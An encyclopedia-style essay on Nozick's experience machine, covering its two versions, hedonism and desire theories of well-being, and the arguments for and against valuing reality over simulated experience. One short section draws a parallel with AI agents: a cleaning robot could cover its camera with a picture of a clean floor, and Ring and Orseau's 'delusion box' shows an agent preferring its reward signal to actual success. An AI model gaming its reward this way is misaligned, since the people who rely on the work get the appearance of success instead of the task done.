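# The experience machine and the preference for real over simulated outcomes

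## What the thought experiment asks

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they want, so lifelike that they believe it is real. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) used it in *The Experience Machine* to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He expected readers to refuse a life on the machine, and he took the refusal as a sign that something else does matter. Philosophers have mostly used the case to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that pleasure and pain alone determine how good or bad a life is for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics textbooks came to present hedonism as plainly false because of this one case, until experiments on why people refuse the machine began to cast doubt on that conclusion.

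Nozick introduced the experience machine as a digression in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a work of political philosophy whose main argument is about something else. Feldman (2011), in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, counts only four paragraphs on it. Nozick ends the passage by saying that until someone works out what matters for people besides experience, and shows that it does not matter for animals too, nobody can reasonably claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what people may do to them. He returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he stated his question more exactly.

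### The two versions

In the 1974 version, "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached. The person thinks and feels that he is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. The 1989 machine works in the same way but offers grander experiences (a great poem, world peace, loving someone and being loved in return). The versions differ mainly in the conditions Nozick attached, each of which removes a reason for refusing that is unrelated to the question.

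Nozick's 1974 and 1989 versions both ask whether to plug in for life. In the 1974 version, the user chose that life in instalments. Every two years he came out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours and picked the next two years from a library that businesses had compiled by studying other people's lives. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 1974 stay as two years, which is not quite right.) The library deals with the worry that a person might miss out on experiences he would never have thought of. The breaks are less helpful, because during them the user learns where he has been, and a hedonist can fairly count the misery of that against the machine. When the philosopher Dan Weijers tried the 1974 version on students, 9% of those who refused gave the breaks as a reason. In the 1989 version, the user can program a day, a year or everything to come, and the only question is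 whether to enter for the rest of one's life. Nozick did not object to a visit, which might teach a person something or give pleasures that are fine in small amounts. He wanted readers to compare whole lives, because a theory of well-being is about how lives go.

In both versions, the user does not know that he is on the machine. According to the 1989 text, remembering that he had plugged in would spoil his pleasures. If he remembered, a hedonist could reply that life on the machine is not so pleasant, since the user would keep recalling that his friends are simulated. Because the user forgets, whatever is wrong with the machine must be something he cannot feel.

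However, Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, points out that a person deciding whether to plug in, as the reader is asked to do, still knows that the experiences will be unreal, and that this knowledge lets in many motives unconnected with her own welfare. It is also unclear how much the machine would have to erase. Christopher Belshaw, a philosopher quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd, and that a person altered enough not to find it odd may no longer be the same person. If so, plugging in is bad for the user because she does not survive it. Nozick invites this reading when he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide", but he is better read as asking readers to assume that the user survives. He makes that condition explicit for another machine, which turns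 people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, notes that the worry about survival could not fully explain why plugging in seems bad anyway. If somebody plugged in a sleeper without her knowledge, the machine would not have to erase any memory of choosing it, yet this would still not seem the best life for her.

The machine's operators changed more. In 1974 they are neuropsychologists and businesses, and Nozick tells readers to ignore the problem of who will service the machines if everyone plugs in. In 1989 they are "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", which removes both the fear of a malicious or greedy operator and the need for a human mechanic to stay behind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with *The Matrix*, where machines that have beaten humanity in a war run the simulation. Someone who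 sides with reality in the film may only be siding against slavery. The reader also has to grant that the machine never breaks down, which Nozick did not spell out in 1974. Many readers find this hard to do, and their doubt is not obviously unreasonable. Hawkins asks how anyone could know that about a real machine.

In both versions, other people may plug in as well, so nobody has to stay out to look after them. Bramble explains why the case needs this condition. A person who plugs in deprives her friends and family of her company, which might make plugging in wrong even if it were best for her, and a reader who sensed that wrong could easily mistake it for a judgement about what is good for her. Hawkins thinks the condition deals with altruism but misses a related motive. She would refuse to plug in because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves, and an assurance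 that they would be all right would be little comfort. She is fairly sure she would want to know even if knowing were not good for her. No condition about other people's welfare can remove this wish to follow their lives, since the machine cuts the user off from them however well they are doing.

Nozick also ruled out some smaller ways of avoiding the question. The distress of the moments before plugging in is trivial next to a lifetime of bliss. An optional random device can add uncertainty to the program, so the life need not be predictable. The alternative to the machine is not a life of torture. In 1989 he asked whether the machine would give "the very best life, or tie for being best", and a person in chronic pain who would gladly plug in has not answered that question. The question also does not depend on whether engineers could build the machine, whether anyone can know they are not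 already inside one, or whether the world inside might count as real in its own way.

Nozick's last instruction is that readers should not work out their answer from a theory they already hold, because then the case could never test the theory. He asks those who say they would plug in to consider whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only after reasoning that nothing but experience could matter. This is a fair request, but he does not ask those who refuse to examine where their own first impulse came from. Much of the later research investigates the source of that impulse.

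### What is good for us and what moves us

In 1974 Nozick moves between three different questions: "Should you plug in?", "Would you plug in?" and "What else can matter to us?" Feldman, quoted by Bramble, complains that Nozick never mentions welfare or intrinsic value in the 1974 text and writes almost entirely about psychology, meaning what people want, what they would choose and what is important to them. On that reading, Nozick was describing what people value and was not addressing any theory of well-being. Bramble replies that the 1989 text settles the matter, since Nozick there calls plugging in a question of value, and that even in 1974 "matters to us" could mean "is good for us". Bramble is probably right about what Nozick came to mean. But the earlier and more famous passage is ambiguous, and this has caused a good deal of confusion because the case can bear on two kinds of hedonism.

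Prudential hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Psychological hedonism is the view that people are ultimately motivated only by getting pleasure and avoiding pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, merged a doctrine about what motivates people with one about what is worth pursuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* finds both in the opening sentences of his main work, where he claims that pleasure and pain show people what they ought to do and determine what they will do.

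In *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, Kawall (1999) distinguishes psychological from prudential hedonism using the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. If the soldier acts only for his comrades' sake, psychological hedonism is false, because his motive is not his own pleasure. Prudential hedonism could still be true. A prudential hedonist can accept the natural description of the soldier as giving up his own good for the good of others, since he lost all the pleasure that the rest of his life would have held. A psychological hedonist has to explain his motive differently. The soldier may have expected a joyful afterlife or half a second's pleasure in being a hero, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples. Such explanations are implausible, though hard to disprove.

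People might also be built to pursue only pleasure, even though other things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for them whether they pursue them or not. So a person's refusal to plug in is evidence about what motivates her, but concluding anything from it about what is good for her requires a further argument.

### From pleasure to every mental state

Philosophers had long criticized prudential hedonism, and Nozick was not the first to do so by imagining electrodes in the brain. J. J. C. Smart had described a cruder device in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He began with experiments by the psychologists Olds and Milner, who put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Rats would ignore food to get to the lever, and some pressed it every few seconds for hours. Smart then imagined a bald man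 with several electrodes in his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking, who works a few hours a week and spends the rest of his time at the switch.

Smart stipulated that the operator does his full share of work, comes home to a few contented hours under the current and suffers no bad effects. This removed the objections that such a man would wear himself out, or that the human race would die out while everyone sat at the switch, much as Nozick later removed objections to the experience machine. Smart concluded that a pure hedonist would have to call a society of such people the goal of all our striving. He wavered himself, wanting to say that men were made for higher things but conceding that evolution had not made them for anything. In the end he attributed the dispute to an ultimate difference in attitude.

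Smart also noticed that a person may know he would be perfectly contented as an electrode operator from tomorrow, and still be annoyed today to hear that he is to become one. Smart thought this explains some of the reluctance to call the operator happy, because calling someone happy partly expresses a favourable attitude to the prospect of being like him. A reader who recoils from Nozick's experience machine is likewise reporting an attitude held from outside it.

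Unlike Nozick's user, Smart's operator knows exactly what he is doing, has no false beliefs and goes to work in the morning. People may object only because his pleasures are so meagre. Within the utilitarian tradition, John Stuart Mill had already answered that complaint by arguing that some pleasures are higher than others. His answer doesn't work against the experience machine, which can supply higher pleasures, such as the experience of writing a poem, as easily as the taste of dinner.

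The same goes for states of mind that are not pleasures. Hawkins discusses the story that Sigmund Freud, in his last illness, preferred thinking in torment to having drugs dull his mind. If Freud chose well for himself, then pleasure is not the only good state of mind, which counts against traditional hedonism. But clear thinking is also a state of mind, so a theorist could add it to the list of good experiences and still hold that only experience counts. Older critics of hedonism mostly argued about which mental states belong on that list. The machine can provide every experience on the list, including thinking clearly through pain, so a person who still finds something missing is objecting to the view that only experience counts.

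The mental-state theory of well-being, which Hawkins calls experientialism, is a family of views. Kawall defines it as the claim that an event can make someone better or worse off only by entering her mental life. He counts character traits as part of mental life, a broader definition than most writers use, but the machine bears most directly on theories about how experience is from the inside. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, gives the usual classification, in which the rivals are desire theories, where a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, and objective-list theories, where certain things are good for her whatever she wants. Hedonism is one mental-state theory among several. van der Deijl defends a wider one, in which experiences such as self-understanding can add to well-being beyond the pleasure in them, so long as the person enjoys them. In another version,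 well-being consists in believing that one is getting what one wants, whether or not the belief is true.

All of these theorists can accept that events in the world matter. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better on any of their views, but only through its effects on the winner's mind, such as the pleasure it brings. Someone who dreams of winning and never wakes up does just as well. Nozick was testing this commitment, which all of them share.

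### The parallel question for artificial agents

A similar choice arises in artificial intelligence, whether or not the system involved has experiences. An agent is a system that takes in observations, such as camera images, and chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, the agent also receives a reward, a number that scores its behaviour, and training makes actions that brought high reward more likely. An agent's utility function is the rule it uses to rank outcomes when it chooses. The rule might rank them by the reward the agent will receive, by what it will observe, or by how the world will be, as far as the agent can model it. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows a clean floor. The robot can earn the reward by cleaning, or by taping a picture of a clean floor over the lens.

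The question is whether an agent would choose the signal of success over actual success. The AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau generalized the taped-over lens as the "delusion box". The case only partly resembles Nozick's. He asked what is good for a person, but a cleaning robot may have no good of its own, so the question about the robot is only what it will do. The robot also doesn't need to forget anything. Remembering the tank would ruin the pleasures of Nozick's user, whereas an agent that ranks outcomes by reward alone could accurately model the tape, the lens and the dirty floor and still have no reason to take the picture down.

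## The argument against hedonism, premise by premise

Nozick described a machine and said how he expected people to feel about it, but he never wrote out a step-by-step argument against hedonism. Philosophers who cite him have had to supply the steps themselves, and their versions differ. The argument can start from what people want, from a judgment about which life is better for the person who lives it, or from the need to explain why people care about reality. The conclusion is always that prudential hedonism is false, but an objection that defeats one version may not affect another.

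### From what people want to what is good for them

The desire argument runs like this:

1. Most people, offered the experience machine, would not want to plug in.
2. If a person would not want a certain life, that life is not the best one for her.
3. So plugging in is not best for most people.
4. If hedonism were true, plugging in would be best for them.
5. So hedonism is false.

The surveys so far support the first premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84% of the people who read Nozick's 1974 version in Weijers's survey were against plugging in, as were 71% of those who read a shorter version by Hindriks and Douven.

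The second premise is much weaker. People want things that are bad for them and avoid things that would do them good, such as a visit to the dentist. Widespread agreement does not support the premise either. As the encyclopedia points out, most people value wealth, but it does not follow that someone indifferent to wealth has made a mistake.

A philosopher can infer what is good for people from what they prefer by adopting a desire theory, which ties well-being to getting what one wants. But a hedonist rejects desire theories, so using one as a premise begs the question against her. In *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, Baber (2008) argues that the whole thought experiment presupposes a desire theory, so whatever people answer, it cannot give anyone a reason to accept or reject any account of well-being. It cannot support even a desire theory, because it already assumes one. Baber is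 right about the desire argument, but whether her objection defeats the whole thought experiment depends on whether the argument has to appeal to what people want.

By 1989, at least, Nozick did not base his objection to the machine on people's desires. In *The Examined Life*, he wrote that he was not calling the machine defective simply because it fails to give people something they desire, since that would make getting what one desires the basic standard. He claimed that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important. Bramble takes this as an explicit rejection of the desire argument, in which reality is good for people because they want it, and it is hard to read it any other way. On Bramble's reading, Nozick asks "Would you plug in?" only to make life in the machine vivid, so that the reader can see that something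 is wrong with it, and he could have left the question out.

Still, critics had some excuse for attributing the desire argument to Nozick, since the 1974 text concludes that people learn that something besides experience matters by realizing they would not use the machine. In one parenthesis, Nozick asks why people want to do things rather than merely have the experience of doing them, but he doesn't answer the question until his 1989 remark.

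People's choices might also serve as evidence about well-being without being what makes a life good. Hawkins sets out a version of this kind:

1. If some mental-state theory is true, most people who consider the machine will want to plug in.
2. Most people who consider it do not want to.
3. So no mental-state theory is true.

In this version of the argument, a refusal to plug in counts against hedonism as a failed prediction counts against a scientific theory. But hedonism alone does not predict what anyone will choose. To predict that people will plug in, we must also assume that they recognize the machine life as best for them and choose solely for their own good.

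Many people do not choose that way. Some of Weijers's participants refused because they had responsibilities to others, and one philosopher in a 2018 survey by Löhr answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Someone who stays out for her son's sake may be sure she would have been better off inside. Nozick tried to exclude such reasons by stipulating that other people can plug in too, but respondents evidently do not always accept this.

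Even a convinced hedonist could refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a hedonistic utilitarian, who believes that she ought to produce as much happiness as she can for everyone. As long as other people remain outside the machine, she should probably stay out too, because she thinks life on it is blissful and she might persuade two of them to plug in, which would produce more happiness than plugging in herself.

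A fair test would count only the refusals that people make for their own sake. Hawkins argues that this leads to a dilemma. Sorting self-interested reasons from other reasons requires a theory of well-being, and bringing one in at this stage begs the question against the hedonist. Without the sorting, it is unclear what a refusal shows. She may overstate the need for a theory, since we can see without one that a parent who refuses out of duty to a child is not thinking mainly of himself. But the refusals that matter most to the argument are also the hardest to sort, including Hawkins's own, which comes from a wish to know what becomes of the people she loves. A critic of hedonism can say that knowing would be good for her, and a hedonist can say that she is only curious.

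### From a judgment about the life itself

Bramble reconstructs the argument without mentioning choice or desire:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. Hedonism entails that plugging in would be best for her.
3. So hedonism is false.

Feldman denies that this argument is in the 1974 text, but it is the version that has mattered most in recent work on well-being. The argument is valid, so a hedonist has to reject one of its premises.

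The judgment that plugging in would not be best leaves open whether it is sometimes reasonable. Hawkins suggests thinking of a theory of well-being as a ranking of possible lives. Hedonists rank lives by pleasure minus pain, which puts life on a perfect machine at the top. Someone can deny that it belongs at the top without saying where it does belong, and only someone who put it at the very bottom would have to hold that plugging in never makes sense. The fact that someone in chronic pain might reasonably plug in therefore doesn't support hedonism. Hawkins notes that many philosophers who reject hedonism would agree that plugging in might be reasonable in such a case, since they also count happiness as an important good.

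Nozick gave no argument for this judgment, and Bramble thinks he never meant to. He expected readers to find it obvious after considering the case, and even some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism admit that they find it so. The closest he came to supporting it was a second case, about one's children. Few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfactions that all rested on deceptions the child never detected, with critics who only pretended to admire his work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful. The example is well chosen because parents mostly wish for their child's own good, so duty and curiosity interfere less than when readers choose for themselves.

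A hedonist may complain that this version begs the question too, since nobody can accept both premises and remain a hedonist. In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) answers the same complaint about his own argument, which compares two lives that feel exactly alike. The premises of any valid argument guarantee its conclusion, yet not all valid arguments beg the question. An argument begs the question if people would have no reason to believe a premise unless they already believed the conclusion. Many readers feel that something is missing from the machine life before they have any view about hedonism, so the judgment seems to pass this test. Lin concludes that the experience machine gives some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one, and that seems about right for Bramble's version too.

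Bramble's version also avoids some objections that defeat the desire argument. Many people may refuse to plug in because they dread having wires in their skulls or worry that the machine will break down. Bramble argues that Nozick could accept this, because we can ask directly whether it would be best for a complete stranger to be on a machine that in fact never breaks down. Bramble thinks most people who ask themselves this still answer no.

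But whatever distorts a choice can distort a judgment too. A reader who finds the tank repellent may feel that it must be bad for the person in it. Another may think that the life is meaningless or morally idle, and mistake this for a view about how well the person's life goes. Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, argues that telling readers to ignore irrelevant considerations is not enough, because intuitions do not always respond to stipulation. The case has to contain concrete details that would make those considerations irrelevant. So Bramble's version avoids the gap between wanting and value, but it still depends on where people's reactions come from.

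The remaining premise is that hedonism entails that plugging in would be best. Strictly, hedonism entails only that it would be best or tied for best, since a real life could in principle contain as much pleasure. Hawkins thinks such a tie is extremely unlikely, and the machine would still be the more dependable choice.

Some defenders of hedonism reply that there are pleasures no machine could provide. Bramble considers the pleasure of acting freely, which may require real choices, and Nozick thought that a person on the machine would make none. However, the machine could improve the options that seem open to the user and let her choose. Bramble has more sympathy for the idea that simulated companions would lack the subtle gestures and expressions on which the pleasures of love depend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this contradicts the thought experiment, because Nozick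 says explicitly that the user feels the pleasure of being loved. Bramble also concedes that any missing pleasures would have to be so valuable that nothing the machine provides could make up for them.

Feldman offers a more radical reply, a "truth-adjusted" hedonism on which a pleasure adds more to a person's well-being if she takes it in something true. A user who delights in a career he does not have would then gain less than someone who takes the same delight in a real one. This may well avoid the conclusion that plugging in is best, but a hedonist who adopts it concedes most of what Nozick wanted, because the value of a pleasure now depends on facts outside the person's mind. The view is therefore no longer a mental-state theory, and Lin cites critics who doubt that it is still hedonism.

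### Whether desire theories escape

Many philosophers who use the machine against hedonism hold a desire theory instead. On their account, plugging in is bad for most people because they want real friends and real achievements, and on the machine they would have neither, however sure they were that they had both. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is a serious problem for desire theories too.

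One of their two objections closely follows the argument against hedonism. Suppose that one of the minority of people who want to plug in cares only about how his life feels. All his desires concern his own mental states, so a desire theorist has to agree with the hedonist that plugging in would be best for him. But if that verdict is wrong about people in general, it is not obvious why it should be right about him. Bramble, who had raised a similar worry a year earlier, observes that when people meet someone who would welcome the machine, they tend to think he is making a mistake, and not just about his own preferences.

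In their other objection, Lowe and Stenberg ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. Real friendship and real achievement are hard to come by, whereas the machine is sure to satisfy a desire for pleasant experiences. If her well-being depends only on getting what she wants, she seems to have a reason to start wanting something easier to get. Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, imagines an extreme case, a device that alters a person's desires until they perfectly match the world as it is. The user has no unsatisfied desires left and sinks into apathy, and intuitively she is no better off.

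One of several replies open to desire theorists is to count only the desires people would have if they were better informed or more rational, and hope that nobody in that condition would want to plug in. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, complains that his fellow theorists bring in ideal desires to solve whatever objection comes up. He adds, about a different problem, that a fully informed person could still change his basic preferences. Presumably such a person could also prefer the machine.

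Another reply uses Heathwood's distinction, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, between being disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction counts, a man who would sign up reluctantly, because he thinks he ought to, need not be better off on the machine. The reply does not help with someone who is wholeheartedly attracted to the machine. As for newly formed desires, a desire theorist can deny that creating a desire and then satisfying it benefits anyone, but she then has to explain why acquiring a taste for music seems to enrich a person's life.

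She can also accept that the machine would be best for the rare person who wants nothing but pleasant experiences. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because she rejects the common judgment against the machine only for a few unusual people, while a hedonist rejects it for nearly everyone. But she still has to explain why such a person seems to be making a mistake. If she says that other people are projecting their own wish for reality onto him, a hedonist can say the same about their judgments in every other case.

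None of this would have troubled Nozick, who held that reality matters whether or not anyone wants it. Bramble proposes treating the machine as a joint objection to hedonism and desire theories. Hawkins points out that a critic who rejects both could still hold, for instance, that it is good for a person to know the facts of her own life, even when they are not what she hoped for.

### From caring about reality to its value

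The explanatory argument makes use of people's attitudes without assuming that attitudes create value:

1. Most people care about reality for its own sake, and not only for the experiences it brings them.
2. The best explanation of this is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
3. So contact with reality is probably good for people in itself, and hedonism is probably false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the most convincing version. Nozick similarly remarked that people desire a connection to reality because the connection is important, but he asserted this explanation without comparing it with others. This version does not presuppose a desire theory, so Baber's charge does not apply to it. It also does not require everyone to agree, since people who would happily plug in may be missing something, as a colour-blind person misses a difference that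 others can see.

Even the first premise goes beyond what researchers have observed, which is that people decline an imaginary offer. Researchers infer that these people care about reality. De Brigard (2010) argues that the inference fails because people are averse to giving up the life they have been living, whether real or virtual. Duty to others and distrust of the machine would also lead people to refuse even if they did not value reality for its own sake.

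Even if most people value reality for its own sake, its being good for them is only one possible explanation. False beliefs about food, friends or enemies are harmful, so people could have come to care about the truth because caring about it was useful, just as some people go on caring about money after they have more than they can spend. People can also value something for its own sake without its being good for them, as a person may value the survival of a forest she will never visit. A defender of the argument also needs to explain how the goodness of reality leads people to want it. Perhaps they simply recognize that it is good, but how they do so would still need explaining.

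The encyclopedia says that good evidence for a hypothesis is consistent only with that hypothesis. This is too strict, since hardly any evidence would qualify. It is enough that people would be more likely to refuse the machine if reality were good for them than if a rival explanation were true. Let *R* be the refusal, *V* the hypothesis that people refuse because they recognize the value of reality, and *B* the hypothesis that they refuse out of an aversion to change. The refusal multiplies the odds of *V* against *B* by *P*(*R* | *V*) / *P*(*R* | *B*). If an aversion to change would lead just as many people to refuse, this ratio is 1, and the refusal favours neither hypothesis.

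Testing the explanatory argument requires cases in which rival explanations predict different answers. If people refuse the machine because they recognize the value of reality, most of them should still favour reality when they choose for a stranger, or when they imagine that they are already on the machine and may leave. If they refuse because they are averse to change, their answers should depend on whether the person in the story starts in reality or on the machine. Different people may refuse for different reasons, and a rival that accounts for half of the refusals weakens the argument without destroying it. A successful rival would remove a piece of evidence against hedonism, but it would not show that hedonism is true. Weijers (2014) designed a scenario to be relatively free of biases such as aversion to change, and concluded that it gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state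 theories.

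## What the machine is said to leave out

If contact with reality is good for people, that contact could consist of real action, real relationships or true beliefs about one's own life. Life on the experience machine lacks all three. Each can be present or absent without the others, so a reader who dislikes the machine may be objecting to the loss of only one.

### Nozick's three reasons

In 1974 Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person. They also want more than a man-made reality, a world no deeper than what people can construct.

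Someone who wants the experience of writing a novel usually wants it because she wants to write one. The machine lets her feel that she is composing good sentences, but in the 1974 version the electrodes produce her thoughts as well as her sensations, so she composes nothing. A different machine could leave her thinking alone and supply only a desk, quiet and years of time. She would then be writing a real novel in the tank, even if nobody outside ever read it. A mathematician could prove a real theorem there. The user of the 1974 machine cannot act because her experiences are scripted, and a machine could give people very pleasant lives without a script.

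Nozick claims that a person who has spent a long time in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", and that there is no answer to whether he is courageous, kind or witty. This seems too strong. A man who was kind when he plugged in presumably keeps his kind dispositions, as he does when he is asleep. Nozick could reply that these dispositions amount to nothing if the man never acts on them, which is more plausible after forty years than after a weekend. But if the machine left his choices free, he would still have a character, since he could run into what he believed was a burning house. And if character traits are part of mental life, as they are on Kawall's broad definition, a mental-state theorist could accept Nozick's complaint and keep her theory.

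The complaint about a man-made reality appeals to people who hope for contact with something deeper, often in a religious sense. Nozick thought it explained why people disagree so bitterly about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way of reaching that deeper reality. Many readers have no such hope, and "man-made" is a poor fit for the 1989 version, in which the machine comes from another galaxy. Perhaps the real objection is to living in a place designed for one's satisfaction, whoever designed it. In his survey, Weijers treated the answer that the machine seems "scary or unnatural" as a sign of overactive imagination, meaning that the respondent had added something to the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair, since artificiality is one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing. This criticism is right about "unnatural"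 but hardly applies to "scary".

Nozick does not mention other people in any of the three reasons, which is odd, because making a friend is one of the first experiences he has the machine provide. Being loved by someone fits none of the reasons, since it is not an action or a trait and requires no reality deeper than the person who loves them. Nozick gave love more prominence in 1989, and relationships have been central to the discussion since.

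### The transformation machine and the result machine

Nozick tested his reasons by imagining further machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. The transformation machine turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, while they remain themselves. Suppose a timid, impatient man could use it to become brave and patient, then plug into the experience machine for life. He would have both the character and the experiences he wanted, but Nozick thinks that surely nobody would do this, and infers that something matters besides experience and character. He also considers whether people would refuse because the man's experiences are unconnected with what he is like. But limiting the experience machine to experiences that a person of his kind could have does not seem to help.

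Perhaps people want to make a difference in the world. Nozick's result machine would bring about any result the user would have produced and add her contribution to any joint activity. A doctor who spent her life on both machines would have the experience of treating patients, and the patients she would have cured outside would get well. Nozick says that what is most disturbing about such machines is that they live people's lives for them, and suggests that people may want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

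The doctor is a harder case than he allows. If she went into medicine so that sick people would recover, the result machine has given her what she wanted. If she still feels cheated, it must be partly because she wanted to be the one who cured them, and that part of her ambition was about herself. It is a respectable ambition, but it is much less than what seemed to be at stake when the experience machine made her life useless to everyone. The remaining objections are that she did not cure the patients and that she wrongly believes she did.

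Adding machines in this way can show that a list of reasons is incomplete, if the remaining reluctance really is about something missing, but it cannot show that a list is complete. The added machines also raise new worries. Nozick notes that some people would refuse the transformation machine because it seems like cheating. He gives this objection little weight, since a single use would leave plenty of new challenges and people do not earn their genes or early childhood either. Unlimited use troubles him more, because someone who could become good at anything by pressing a button might have nothing left to strive for.

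In *The Examined Life* he proposed a more unified account, in which people want a life and a self to which happiness is a fitting response. Pride, gratitude and love are about something, so if a user is proud of a poem that the machine wrote, her pride is not a fitting response to anything in her life. This helps explain why losing action, friends and truth seems like one kind of loss. But it does not settle how much of the world has to be as it seems for happiness to be fitting.

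### Deception and simulation

How much contact with reality a person has on an experience machine depends on whether the people she meets there have minds. It also depends on how wrong she is about the outside world and about the world she seems to live in.

Not every false belief matters much. Most people are badly wrong about what a table is at the level of physics, and this does them little harm. The damaging errors are about things that a person has built her life around. Suppose that a user spends thirty years cataloguing the birds of a simulated island. If the machine runs a stable population of birds with habits she can discover, she is learning about something, though it isn't what she thinks it is. Another machine could give her exactly the same pleasure by inventing each bird as she looks at it and making her overlook the contradictions, but then there would be nothing for her to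 get right.

A person can also be deceived without any machine. In *Me and My Life* (1994), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies contented, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is a success. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his neighbours only pretended to respect him because he gave money to charity. His business partner was embezzling, and the company would soon be bankrupt. The businessman lived and acted in the real world among real people, but he lacked the love, respect and success he thought he had, as well as true beliefs about them. A man whose family did love him could have had a life that felt exactly the same, and a separate argument against hedonism starts from such pairs of lives.

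Kagan suggested that the businessman was perhaps well off although his life went badly, because whatever is good for a person must make a difference to the person's body or mind, and the wife's affair changed neither. A mental-state theorist could accept this, and so agree that something is wrong with the life and deny that it is a lack of well-being. But the distinction is hard to maintain. If the businessman had learned the truth on his last day, he would surely have thought that the years of deception had been bad for him, not just the day he found out. Thomas Nagel argued similarly in *Death* (1970) that finding out about a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is already bad for them.

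The user of a solitary machine has no wife who could be unfaithful. The figures around him are crude simulations without minds, and the machine makes him find them convincing. He has no relationships, he affects nobody, and almost everything he believes about his life is false. But a user can be just as alone without being deceived about relationships. For example, a woman who spends her days walking in simulated mountains, with no simulated companions, has no false beliefs about being loved. Her life resembles a hermit's, and many people would find it sad without finding it fraudulent.

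A shared virtual world is very different from a solitary machine. Suppose that many people lie in tanks and meet in one simulation, as in *The Matrix* but without the enslavement, and that none of them knows it. They talk, quarrel, keep promises and bring up children together. When a woman there believes that her husband loves her, she may well be right. She doesn't know where she is, what her surroundings consist of or who runs them. Her ignorance is serious, particularly if the operators can't be trusted, but it leaves her marriage and most of her achievements intact. If people are much more willing to live in this world than on a solitary machine, then relationships account for a large part of the usual refusal to plug in. Experimenters can test this by varying whether people would lose their relationships by making a given choice.

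Finally, someone who enters a simulation knowingly and remembers where she is need not have any false beliefs about it. Whether she has company depends on who else is there. A widower who spends his evenings with a simulation of his wife, and never forgets what it is, is not deceived, but he does not have his wife's love. Anyone who stays in the simulation for good also stops affecting the world outside.

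| Case | Are there other minds? | What is the person wrong about? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived businessman | Yes | His family, reputation and company | Love, respect, success and true beliefs about them |
| Solitary machine with simulated companions | No | Nearly everything, including whether anyone is there | Relationships, effects on others and true beliefs about his life |
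| Shared virtual world, users unaware | Yes | Where she is and who runs the place | Knowledge of her situation |
| Simulation entered knowingly | Sometimes | Nothing important | Company, if she is alone, and a part in the world outside |

Only some of a user's pleasures depend on his forgetting that he is on a machine. He can enjoy music, a landscape or a hard puzzle while knowing that a machine produces it, but the pleasure of being loved would mostly disappear if he knew that nobody was there. Knowing about the machine would ruin the pleasures in which people believe they are in touch with something beyond their own experience.

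### Whether virtual worlds are real

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual reality is genuine reality. On his view, a virtual tree is a digital object, a pattern of data in a computer. It exists whether or not anyone is thinking about it, and it affects other digital objects and the people who use the system. It need not be an illusion, because an experienced user sees it as a virtual tree. Whether a virtual thing is a genuine instance of its kind depends on the kind, so a conversation in a virtual world is a real conversation even though a virtual kitten is not a real kitten.

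Chalmers makes a stronger claim about people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation. They learned the word "tree" from digital trees, so digital trees are what they mean by it, and they are usually right when they say that there is a tree in the garden. They are wrong about the underlying nature of trees, much as people were wrong about matter before modern physics. Someone who enters as an adult differs, at least at first, because her words still refer to things outside the simulation.

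He concludes that people could in principle live good lives in virtual worlds, and he distinguishes such worlds from Nozick's machine. Users of ordinary virtual reality know they are using it, make their own choices and can meet other people there. Nozick disagreed about the metaphysics, writing in *Forbes* in 2000 that even if everybody were plugged into the same virtual reality, this would not make its contents truly real. But the value of a shared world doesn't depend much on who is right about this. Two friends who talk by telephone are in contact whatever a telephone signal is, and so are two friends who meet as digital figures.

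Chalmers's argument does much less for the deceived user of the solitary machine. It may show that the figure he takes for his wife is a real digital object, but he also believes that she loves him, and a digital object without a mind does not. A lifelong user might mean something digital by "tree", which could make his beliefs about trees true, but he cannot mean something digital by "love". He knows from his own case what it is to love someone, and he believes that his wife feels something similar. Likewise, the woman with the catalogue cannot have true beliefs about birds that the machine never simulated consistently.

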